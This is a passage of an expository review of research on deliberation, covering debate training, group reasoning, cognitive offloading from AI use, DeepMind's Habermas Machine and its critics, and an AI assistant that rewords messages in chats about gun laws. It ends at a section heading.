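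Whatever its size, the correlation may not be an effect of training. Students who join a debating team often already read more and argue better than other students, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate what debating taught them. Testing the same students before and after avoids this problem, but their gains still include any progress they would have made without debating. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2015), a meta-analysis, concluded that critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education. *Developing Critical Thinking Skills in High Ability Adolescents* (Walker and Kettler, 2020) reported a gain of d = 0.40 on a standard test after a course in debate and argument analysis. The study had no control group, so some of that gain may have come from other lessons or from taking the test a second time.

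*Interscholastic policy debate promotes critical thinking and college-going* (Schueler and Larned, 2023) used much better data, covering ten years and 3,515 Boston students who had debated at some point. In policy debate, teams of two spend a school year on one topic, such as immigration or arms sales, and argue for or against a proposal in rounds of 75 to 90 minutes. Schueler and Larned explain in Education Next's *Resolved* that the debaters had read better in elementary school than classmates who never joined. To account for this, they compared each student's scores in debating years with the same student's scores in other years, which removes the effect of any trait that stays constant.

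Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in the years students debated, or about two-thirds of a typical year's learning at that age. Students who started in the bottom quarter gained 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the best readers. The gain was larger on questions about the main idea of a passage or the evidence for a claim (0.10) than on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation (0.06). Maths scores barely changed, which suggests that the students were not simply working harder in the years they debated.

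This design still does not account for traits that change over time. A fourteen-year-old who becomes interested in politics might join the debating team and start reading newspapers at the same time, and reading newspapers could raise their reading score but not their maths score. The study also measures the outcome with a state reading exam, which overlaps with critical thinking but does not test it directly.

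The differences in graduation rates are larger but less certain. Within five years, 80 per cent of debaters had finished high school, compared with 68 per cent of similar students at schools without a team. Among debaters, 53 per cent enrolled in college or other further study, against 41 per cent of the comparison group. But every debater had chosen to give up evenings and weekends, which many students in the comparison group would not have done. Schueler and Larned acknowledge that selection could account for some or all of the difference in further study.

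Random assignment would deal with the problem. In *Academic Debate*, Fiala (2017) registered a trial in which a coin flip decided which high school classes received four compulsory debating workshops over a year. The tests included a Czech standardised exam and an exercise in spotting fake news. Fiala finished collecting data on 650 students in 30 classes by January 2019, but the registry entry listed no results when it was last updated in March 2024. Fiala estimated that the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.47 standard deviations or more, so a null result would not rule out a gain as small as Boston's.

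### Practice against classmates

Deanna Kuhn, a psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University, avoided the selection problem differently, by teaching argument to whole classes. For a three-year study with Amanda Crowell (2011), a New York middle school divided its new sixth-graders into three matched classes, and the researchers picked two at random for a twice-weekly course. Pupils in the course chose a side on a question such as whether parents should be allowed to homeschool their children. Working in pairs, they argued by online chat with a series of opposing pairs. While they waited for each reply, they reviewed the transcript and looked for better rebuttals. Each topic ended with a class debate and an essay, and the pupils covered four topics a year. The third class spent the same hours on teacher-led discussions and wrote 14 essays a year.

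Once a year, all the pupils wrote about whether experienced teachers should earn more than new ones, a question from outside the course. At the start, 35 per cent of each group criticised the opposing position as well as praising their own. After three years, 79 per cent of the pupils who had practised argument did so, compared with 29 per cent of the comparison class. Thirty per cent of the pupils who had practised argument also conceded a weakness in their own position or a strength in the other, which nobody in the comparison class did. When Kuhn and Crowell asked the pupils what information would help them argue the question, those who had practised argument listed 4.2 questions on average and the comparison class listed 0.3.

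The two groups also wrote about assisted dying, which was new to both. Their average number of criticisms of the opposing position differed by about 0.9 standard deviations, far more than any effect in Boston. The difference was larger partly because Kuhn and Crowell counted moves that students practised every week in the course, while a reading exam covers much more. Because there were only three classes, a better teacher or a livelier group may also have contributed. But the comparison class had more practice in writing essays and still wrote more one-sided ones.

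John Stuart Mill thought that people need to hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them. Iordanou and Kuhn tested this in *Contemplating the Opposition* with 127 young adolescents, who all had the same information and argued with classmates who disagreed. Some received the opposing arguments as the words of people known to hold that view. Iordanou and Kuhn report that this group wrote better essays, even on a topic they had not discussed, and kept its advantage in a second year. If the result holds for adults, competitive debaters who argue an assigned side and people who practise against a chatbot would miss this benefit.

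### Why groups solve problems that individuals miss

In their argumentative theory of reasoning (2011), the French cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that humans evolved the ability to reason in order to convince others and to judge other people's arguments. On this view, people look mostly for reasons that support their own side, and settle for weak ones, because in a conversation someone else will raise the objections. They judge other people's reasons more strictly because they do not want to be misled. Arguing with others should therefore help people reason better, since others can correct a bias that goes unchecked when someone reasons alone.

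Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then showed them some of their own explanations as if another participant had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own explanation.

Some striking evidence comes from a puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver must decide which cards they need to turn over to test the claim that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

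Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would break the rule. The correct choice is therefore to turn over the E, which may have an odd number behind it, and the 7, which may have a vowel behind it. The K is irrelevant because the rule does not restrict consonants, and so is the 4, because either kind of letter behind it would be consistent with the rule. Most people choose the E alone or the E and the 4, apparently because they look for cards that fit the rule rather than cards that could break it.

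Sperber and Mercier note in *Reasoning as a social competence* that only about 10 per cent of people solve the task alone. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), 9 per cent of individuals solved it, compared with 70 per cent of small groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists two later results: 9 per cent of individuals against 50 per cent of groups, and 20 per cent of individuals against 63 per cent of groups.

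Many groups worked out an answer that no member would have found alone, rather than copying a member who already knew it. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 38 per cent of groups of five would include such a person (1 − 0.91⁵), yet 70 per cent of groups succeeded. Using other logic problems, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) found that the exchange of arguments explained the improvement better than the confidence of whoever was right.

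In the card task, one person can demonstrate the answer to others by pointing out that an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Nobody can demonstrate in this way that the town should close Mill Street, because people weigh children's safety and shops' income differently. The results therefore support discussion most clearly on questions of fact or logic, which are only part of most political disputes.

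Even in logic, groups can do worse than individuals when everyone agrees with the conclusion. Massolo and colleagues asked Argentinian students, alone or in groups of three to five, whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument said that no writers are actresses and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow. On arguments like this, individuals were right about 61 per cent of the time and groups about 50 per cent, although groups did better on valid arguments and slightly better overall. The exact gap is uncertain because the statistical tests treated members of a group as if they had answered independently.

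### Group polarization and the wish to win

People give little scrutiny to an argument they all agree with, which may also explain group polarization, the move to extremes that Sunstein and colleagues observed among like-minded people in Colorado. In an experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969), French students who thought well of President de Gaulle thought better of him after discussing him together, and their poor opinion of Americans got worse. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts both results, because nobody in a group that agrees has a motive to look for flaws.

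A debating competition guarantees disagreement, but judges reward the side that argues better, even if it is wrong. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare, so any difference between the two sides' beliefs just before the debate must have come from preparing to argue or from chance.

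Across 19 motions, debaters were more likely to believe a statement if it helped their side, even though accurate estimates improved their chance of a cash prize. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain. If true, this would help the side supporting the motion. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. The effects on belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation.

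After an hour of debate, debaters reported more arguments for the other side, but the difference in beliefs was about the same. Increasing the prize for accuracy tenfold had no clear effect either. Experienced and successful debaters distorted the facts less, but were just as overconfident about their side. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores, so the judges may have been rewarding conviction.

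Debating may still be useful as training. The effects were only about a fifth as large as those in laboratory experiments, and debaters who switch sides between rounds may find that the distortions cancel out. That cannot happen for a party spokesperson or lobbyist who argues the same side for years. Competition can even help when the answer is provable. Massolo and colleagues cite evidence that it also improves performance on the card task.

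### Thinking before talking

The political theorist Robert Goodin (2000) argues that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads. In what he calls "deliberation within", people imagine the situation and arguments of others and weigh them against their own. This would make it easier to deliberate in a large population, because a citizen cannot talk with millions of people but can imagine how a decision would affect many kinds of people.

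Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) looked for this process in a citizens' jury of 12 people who considered the future of a road through a rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' views changed more while they read, visited the site and heard experts than during the formal discussion that followed. But the information came first, so it could change their minds before the discussion began. The jurors also knew throughout that they would have to discuss the matter.

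Philip Tetlock (1983) found that people thought about an issue in a more balanced way if they expected to justify their opinion to someone whose views they did not know. People who knew that their audience was liberal or conservative tended to shift their views towards their audience's. So people who expect to meet an opponent may be less biased in private thought than Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests.

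It also matters what people think about. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and discover this only when they try to explain them. The researchers called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to politics by asking Americans to rate their understanding of policies such as carbon emissions trading, and then to explain step by step how one would work. To do this for Mill Street, people would have to say where the cars would go and what would happen at the next junction, whereas someone listing reasons could stop at "children will be safer".

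After explaining a policy, Fernbach's participants rated their understanding of it lower and took less extreme positions. Those who had only listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with about 1,050 people in total, participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. People may learn that they know less than they thought and still support the same policy just as strongly.

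### When AI supplies the reasons

A language model can produce reasons for a position, objections to it and replies to the objections in seconds. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish this use from a chatbot that only asks questions, and cite research linking reliance on AI to cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an aid such as a shopping list or calculator. Offloading often makes sense, but people who hand over the work of arguing may also lose the practice that took years to benefit Kuhn's pupils.

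Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically about roughly 60 per cent of them. They did so less often when they trusted the AI to do the task and more often when they were confident in their own ability. Many said that their work had shifted from gathering information to checking it, and from solving problems to adapting the AI's answers to their needs. But these findings rely on people's own accounts of their thinking, and some participants equated less effort with less critical thought. Trusting a tool with an easy task can also be good judgement.

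Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found a correlation of −0.68 between how much they used AI tools and how well they scored on critical thinking. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for much of the relationship. The correlation is extremely strong for social research, which is a reason for caution. The survey relied heavily on self-reported habits, and overlapping questions about relying on AI and checking information can inflate a correlation. The data also come from a single point in time. People who dislike checking things may use AI more, and age or education may affect both AI use and critical thinking scores.

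Experiments give firmer evidence about AI's effects during a single task. Matthias Stadler and colleagues (2024) had 91 German university students research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe, using either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding but gave weaker justifications for their recommendations. Coders assessed how well the students' reasons supported their conclusions, which is close to what the Discourse Quality Index measures.

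Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. In one, people used either an AI summary or ordinary web links to learn how to start a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who read the summary felt they had learned less deeply and wrote shorter, less original advice, which other people were less willing to follow. The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts. Melumad and Yun concluded that people learn more when they have to find and combine the information themselves. Their experiments do not show that using AI summaries made anyone less able to find and combine information.

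### Whether the loss lasts

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided 54 people from universities around Boston into groups that wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Over three sessions, the researchers recorded participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), as they wrote. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely different parts of the brain coordinate their activity. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two in each of the other groups.

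In a fourth session, nine of the ChatGPT users wrote without it, and their connectivity was still weaker than that of people who had worked unaided all along. Kosmyna and colleagues called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt", and newspapers widely reported it as damage to the brain, which the evidence does not support. Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the study's small sample, EEG analysis and inconsistently reported results. The nine were also writing unaided for the first time, while the others had already practised three times. Weaker connectivity is not in itself a sign of worse thinking, since the brain often works less hard on tasks a person finds easy.

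In more direct tests, researchers let people use AI, then take it away and measure how well they manage alone. Grace Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,222 people in randomized experiments on mathematical problems and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Developers with an AI assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one.

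These experiments show that AI help can cause people to learn less or try less hard, but they measured the result within minutes or hours, on tasks that people were still learning. To show that people lose a skill they already have, researchers would have to follow experienced people for longer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came closest, studying doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomized, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed, and spotting a growth on a screen is a very different skill from judging an argument.

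How people use AI seems to make a large difference. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor or neither. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users then scored 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it than students who had practised alone. The tutor raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well in the exam as those who had practised alone. Both tools ran on GPT-4, but the tutor gave hints without giving away the answers, and teachers had supplied it with hints and common mistakes. Li and colleagues' chatbot applies much the same principle to political discussion by questioning people about their views before they meet.

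## The Habermas Machine experiments and the dispute over them

Unlike the tutors and chatbots in those experiments, which help one person at a time, an AI mediator works with a whole group. It is a language model that takes in the members' views and proposes statements the group might accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed and tested on thousands of people in Britain. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* that October. Participants liked the machine's statements, and their opinions moved closer together. Critics have since disputed whether this amounts to deliberation, and Habermas objected to the use of his name.

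### How the machine works

Each group has about five members, who do not talk to one another. They receive a public policy question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short paragraph giving a position and some reasons.

DeepMind trained a language model, the generative model, to draft group statements. It takes all the members' paragraphs and writes many candidate statements, for instance 32. Another language model, the personalised reward model, takes one member's paragraph and one candidate, and predicts how strongly that member would agree with the candidate. The candidates are then ranked for each member by predicted agreement. The machine runs a simulated election using these rankings as ballots, and shows the group the candidates that did best.

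The members rank these candidates themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement. Each member privately writes a critique of it, for example that it ignores the cost or overstates the group's agreement. The generative model writes new candidates using the critiques, the first statement and the original opinions. After another simulated election and another ranking, the members choose between the first statement and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

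The simulated election uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Suppose that five residents are discussing Mill Street and the machine has three candidates. Statement A would close the street to cars all day, B would close it from eight to nine on school days, and C would keep it open. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Predicted ranking | Residents |
|---|---|
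| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |
| B, then A, then C | 1 |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last with one. But B wins when the options are compared in pairs. It beats A 3–2 because the two residents who want the street open would rather close it for an hour than all day, and it beats C 3–2 with the support of the two who want it closed all day.

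Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of nine, four people rank A above B above C, three rank C above A above B, and two rank B above C above A. Then A beats B 7–2, B beats C 6–3 and C beats A 5–4. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, rating each chain by the winner's votes in its narrowest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of six, more than the five in C's direct win over A. A's direct win over B has a strength of seven, more than the five in B's chain to A through C. So A wins, as it would if C's 5–4 win over A were ignored.

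*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the designers removed parts of the machine in turn, the simulated election proved to do the most to produce statements that groups endorsed. The designers also found that their small reward model, trained on earlier participants' preferences, worked better than a much larger general-purpose model. Language models have improved so much since then that the result might be different now.

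An earlier version by Bakker and colleagues (2022) chose the candidate statement with the highest average predicted agreement. In one test, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input. Those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement, which suggests that the statements reflected what particular people had written rather than just sounding agreeable.

### What the experiments found

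Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 participants in all. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* describes how they compared the machine with human mediators by forming groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate and write a group statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. They also rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

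Participants reported their positions before and after the process, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Positions did not converge in a comparison condition where participants only read one another's opinions.

The researchers also checked whether the statements fairly represented minority opinions. They converted each opinion and statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and used the embeddings to estimate how much each statement drew on the majority's and the minority's opinions. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements, roughly its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones, more than its share. The increase may have occurred because the members least satisfied with the first statement had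 the most to say in their critiques.

The participants' own opinions moved the other way, towards the majority's. This raises Mouffe's warning about agreement, since members of a minority may have found the other side's reasons convincing or may have noticed that they were outnumbered. Tessler and colleagues found no statistical link between a statement's tilt towards one side and changes in what participants believed. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome. This is some evidence against conformity, although people do not always notice when they conform.

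Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that campaigns for choosing decision-makers by lot, helped recruit a sample that matched the country's population. Participants again converged within their groups, and on five of the nine questions opinion across the groups shifted somewhat in the same direction. This might mean that certain arguments are persuasive across different groups, or that most groups started with the same majority view and moved towards it.

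### What the comparisons leave open

The 56–44 result compares the machine with amateur mediators, ordinary participants who wrote a single statement without receiving critiques or revising it. Professional mediators normally spend much of their time finding out why people object to a draft. A fairer test would give human mediators the same critiques and a second attempt, and might also let them use the machine's drafts.

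Opinions converged by a similar amount whether a human mediator or the machine had written the winning statement. This suggests that the procedure of writing an opinion, judging a common statement and criticising it brought people closer together, and that who or what wrote the statement mattered less. The evidence is not conclusive, because the groups chose which statement won, and a group that preferred its human mediator's statement may have been closer to agreement from the start. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign groups to receive only human or only machine statements.

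The experiments also had no condition in which people talked to each other. Reading other people's paragraphs once is a weak alternative to the machine, because readers can't ask what somebody meant or answer an objection. Without groups that talked, like those in Hobolt and colleagues' experiment, nobody can say whether 15 minutes with the machine does more or less than 15 minutes of moderated conversation.

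The outcome had no practical consequences either, so participants lost nothing by accepting a compromise on a question such as whether to privatise the National Health Service, whereas trade unions and hospital managers might lose a great deal. The designers also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, which probably excluded some of the topics on which people find it hardest to agree.

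DeepMind has published the questions and the data, so other researchers can check the analysis. Testing whether the effect replicates requires new participants. When Palomo Hernández (2025) examined the machine in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, only its designers had run experiments with it.

### Habermas disowns the machine

The machine is named after Habermas because, according to the *Science* paper, he proposed that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. DeepMind had not asked him about using his name. On 16 April 2025 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Habermas had distanced himself from the project. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a post on a blog about Habermas and John Rawls, he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently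 using his name for promotion. DeepMind replied that it had "no intention of using the name Habermas" for any future project or service.

The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) used the case to argue for European control of digital spaces. A year later, after Habermas's death, the critic Alex Ross wrote in *The New Yorker* that he had been "horrified" to hear of the scheme (quoted in Simanaitis, *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2*, 2026).

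The machine's name suggests that it puts Habermas's theory into practice. His objection counts against that suggestion but has no bearing on whether participants preferred the statements. The sentence in the *Science* paper mentions ideal conditions without specifying them. The machine's procedure lacks the most important feature of the ideal speech situation because participants cannot question one another.

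### The argument over optimizing for agreement

Palomo Hernández, a political theorist at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Florence, compared the machine with what Habermas wrote in 2022. Habermas still expected people who argue to be open to agreement, but he called consensus "unattainable". The machine, by contrast, must always produce a statement. Palomo Hernández concludes that its designers turned an attitude speakers bring to a discussion into a result the discussion must produce.

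The voting rule supports part of this. A ranking shows which statement people prefer to the others, so one will win even if all five members dislike all of them. The members also cannot report as their result that their positions are irreconcilable. But they did rate how far they agreed with the statements, and the researchers reported that most groups remained divided. The experiment therefore recorded disagreement, although the final statement might not mention it. Adding a "none of these" option to the ballot would remove some of the difficulty.

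Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, grants that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement an artificial consensus generator produces. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas distinguishes rational consensus, in which everyone accepts a conclusion for the same reasons, from compromise, which each side may accept for its own reasons. A parent might endorse closing Mill Street for an hour because it protects children, and a shopkeeper because it heads off a longer closure. Both would rank the statement highly, and the machine would treat their support as identical. It also wouldn't give them the chance to press their interests on one another, which Habermas required of a fair compromise.

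Volpe also raises the issue of moral inclusivity. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion. Five people who endorse a statement cannot speak for a disabled resident who was not in their group. The same is true of any small meeting, but a machine that quickly produces well-written statements beginning "We believe" makes it easier to forget that "we" refers only to the people in the group.

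Palomo Hernández's most forceful objection is that participants always act alone. They write twice and evaluate twice, but nobody has to defend an opinion to anyone else, which in his view excludes deliberation from the outset. In the Mill Street example, a reader of the town's forum could ask whether the resident who wanted the street closed was hoping to sell a house there. A member of one of DeepMind's groups would never learn who had made which argument, and could only criticise the group statement. The machine would then reword the statement without defending the old wording or giving reasons for the change.

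Working alone also has advantages. Tessler and colleagues compare the process to caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets the parties separately, and argue that people may be more candid when the others cannot judge them. The procedure also answers some of Fraser's and Sanders's complaints about meetings, since nobody can interrupt and every opinion goes into the input. Whether every opinion counts equally depends on the reward model, which may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in a dialect or struggle to put their views into words. Participants cannot see these errors the way they can see a chairman ignoring them.

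Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because the machine is designed to select the statement that best satisfies the preferences of the group as a whole. The label fits the 2022 version, which averaged predicted agreement, better than the version using the Schulze method, which ignores how strongly people feel. His main objection to both versions is that deliberative theorists want discussion to help people work out what their preferences should be, while the machine selects statements using preferences it predicts from what people wrote at the start. Writing critiques lets members rethink their views somewhat, but each does so alone.

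He also objects that participants had no say over the agenda, because a language model generated the questions from a list the designers had written, and the designers then filtered them. As he acknowledges, this was a feature of the experiments, and a town could use the machine on questions its residents had chosen. He suggests that research of this kind also serves as marketing for Google, because people who associate AI with social benefits may demand less regulation. Such a motive wouldn't make the results wrong, but it would be a good reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments.

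*Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, takes a milder position. It accepts the statistical findings and argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. On this view, a machine that drafts statements for people who also meet would be welcome.

### The designers' defence

Tessler and colleagues defended the approach in a paper they presented at Columbia University in April 2025, the month of Habermas's disavowal, and released more widely in January 2026. They organised the paper around Fishkin's trilemma, the conflict between political equality, mass participation and deliberation, and asked how far an AI mediator could ease that conflict.

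On equality, they argue that people can see and change how the machine treats different groups. The voting rule is separate from the language models, so a community could replace it with one that gives more weight to minorities. Participants could also see and correct the rankings that the reward model predicted for them. A human mediator's judgment is harder to inspect. But no voting rule can select a minority's view if none of the generative model's candidate statements express it, and the designers' only step to ensure variety among the candidates was to prevent exact duplicates.

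On participation, they argue that a machine can handle far more opinions than a person can. They propose working in stages, because a single statement summarising a thousand opinions would be hard to check. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten results into one. This would yield 111 statements, and at each stage residents could check whether the combined statement was faithful to their own.

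Deciding in stages can distort the result, as districts can in elections. If a plain majority decided at every stage, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Assigning residents to tables at random would make this extremely unlikely, but a view held by 30 per cent of residents would then usually be in the minority at each table, and it could fade a little more each time the machine combined statements. The machine's statements draw on minority opinions as well as the majority's, which should reduce this loss. Tessler and colleagues say researchers still need to test the method in real settings, and warn that larger groups might get short, bland statements.

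Their largest concessions are about deliberation itself. The original machine combined opinions without assessing whether they were well informed, so a group that shared a false belief could get a clear and fair statement of it. They suggest adding expert information, fact-checking by participants, and AI assistants that help people clarify their views beforehand. They also acknowledge that their procedure largely lacks the trust and empathy that often grow when people meet. They consider it an open question whether a policy needs such ties to last.

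Tessler and colleagues base part of their defence on the meaning of "common ground". They take the term from linguistics, where it refers to what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a later discussion. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people may criticise, change or reject. This defence answers much of Palomo Hernández's complaint about compulsory agreement and comes close to the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer describe. But the statements in the 2024 experiments mostly set out shared positions, and the designers selected them for the support they would attract, so a frank account of a disagreement might lose to a vaguer statement that everyone likes.

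The machine also relies on people to state their opinions sincerely. In the election over Mill Street, suppose the two residents who want the street closed all day pretend that an hour's closure would be worse than none. C then beats B 4–1, while B still beats A and A still beats C, both by 3–2. The wins now form a circle, and because the two narrowest are equal, A and C tie for first place and the compromise, B, drops out. The two residents now have a chance of getting the statement they like best, but they also risk getting the one they like least.

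In the simulated election, they would have to do this through the wording of their paragraphs, because the reward model fills in the ballots. Tessler and colleagues accept that some people might learn to do so with repeated use, and that nobody knows how participants would behave if real political interests were at stake. In Habermas's terms, these residents would be acting strategically. In a face-to-face discussion, others could at least ask them why an hour without cars would be so harmful.

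### Whether endorsement is evidence of deliberation

People may endorse a statement because it is well written, because they want to finish the task, or because it commits them to nothing. Everyone on Mill Street could support the sentence "We believe that children should be safe and local shops should do well," but the council couldn't use it to decide what to do. In the experiments, participants rated the machine's statements as more informative than the human ones, so vagueness probably doesn't explain their preference. Good style might partly explain it, since language models write more fluently than most people can in a few minutes.

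Changes of opinion are better evidence than endorsement because they show that the process affected people's views on the issue as well as their view of a text. Participants also gave reasons in their paragraphs, as deliberation requires. They received other people's reasons only through a group statement, but they may have weighed them privately, which Goodin calls "deliberation within."

The reading condition makes this explanation harder to accept. Participants who read one another's paragraphs had access to all the reasons that a group statement could have drawn on, in more detail, yet their positions did not converge. Writing a critique may have made people think harder, which would count as deliberation. Or the group statement may have shown people where the rest of the group was willing to settle, and they moved there for the sake of agreement, which would not count as deliberation.

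Researchers could try to separate these explanations by showing some groups only how many members were on each side, without any statement, and asking other groups to criticise a statement from a different group. If the numbers alone brought people together, conformity would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also ask participants some weeks later to give the best argument for the other side, which people who had gone along with the majority would find difficult. They could also use the Deliberative Reason Index, which scores a group on how well its members' agreement on considerations matches their agreement on policy preferences.

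Endorsement is enough for some purposes. Soham De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to Community Notes, which adds users' notes to misleading posts on the social network X once people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. Their system drafts many combinations of existing notes and selects the one it predicts such people will rate highly. Participants in their experiment preferred the result to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time. Readers of a note only need accurate information that both sides can accept, and they can benefit from it without having deliberated. A town choosing between the interests of its shopkeepers and its schoolchildren also needs the losing side to accept that it had a proper hearing, and the Habermas Machine experiments did not test whether a statement from the machine would achieve that.

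## Trials of AI as a coach or moderator in group discussion

The people who used the Habermas Machine never spoke to one another. In other experiments people do talk, and the AI either prepares them beforehand or helps during the conversation. Some of these tools change only how people express their own reasons, while others supply reasons that nobody in the group has raised. To measure success, some researchers code what participants wrote or record what groups decided, and others ask participants how the conversation felt. These measures sometimes give conflicting results.

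### Rewording messages in a heated chat

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in October 2022 that recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant offered three new wordings for that person's first message of more than four words, and again at every other turn after that, up to four times. The writer could send one of them, edit it or keep the original.

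One suggested wording restated the partner's point, one validated the partner's right to hold a different view, and one was more polite. Suppose someone arguing with a Mill Street shopkeeper types, "You just want to keep your parking spaces." The restating version might begin, "So your deliveries have to come by road," and the validating version, "I can see that the shop matters a lot to you." The polite version would make the same accusation more gently. Participants accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The reworded messages contained more acknowledgement and hedging than the originals but covered the same topics.

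In chats that lasted long enough for at least one suggestion, people whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views and let opponents argue for them, and about 6 points more willing in chats with all four suggestions. The 6-point figure is less certain, because only 44 per cent of participants were in chats that ran to full length, and the comparison assumes that the suggestions did not affect who stayed. People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation more highly, but their willingness to respect opponents rose nearly as much as their partners' did. Views on gun policy changed no more than in the unassisted chats. The researchers found no remaining effect when they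 contacted participants again nearly three months later.

Participants supplied all the reasons in these chats and reported all the main outcomes themselves. Argyle and colleagues defined a good conversation as one in which people feel respected and understood, so they did not score the arguments. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found that a respectful message makes a reasoned reply more likely, which suggests the assistant may have improved the arguments too.

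The assistant weakens one of Habermas's validity claims, sincerity. A partner who reads "I can see that the shop matters a lot to you" takes it as a sign that the writer has listened, when the writer may only have clicked on a suggested message. But the people who clicked on suggestions also became more willing to respect opponents, so the suggestions probably did more than make them appear to listen.

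### Questions before the discussion

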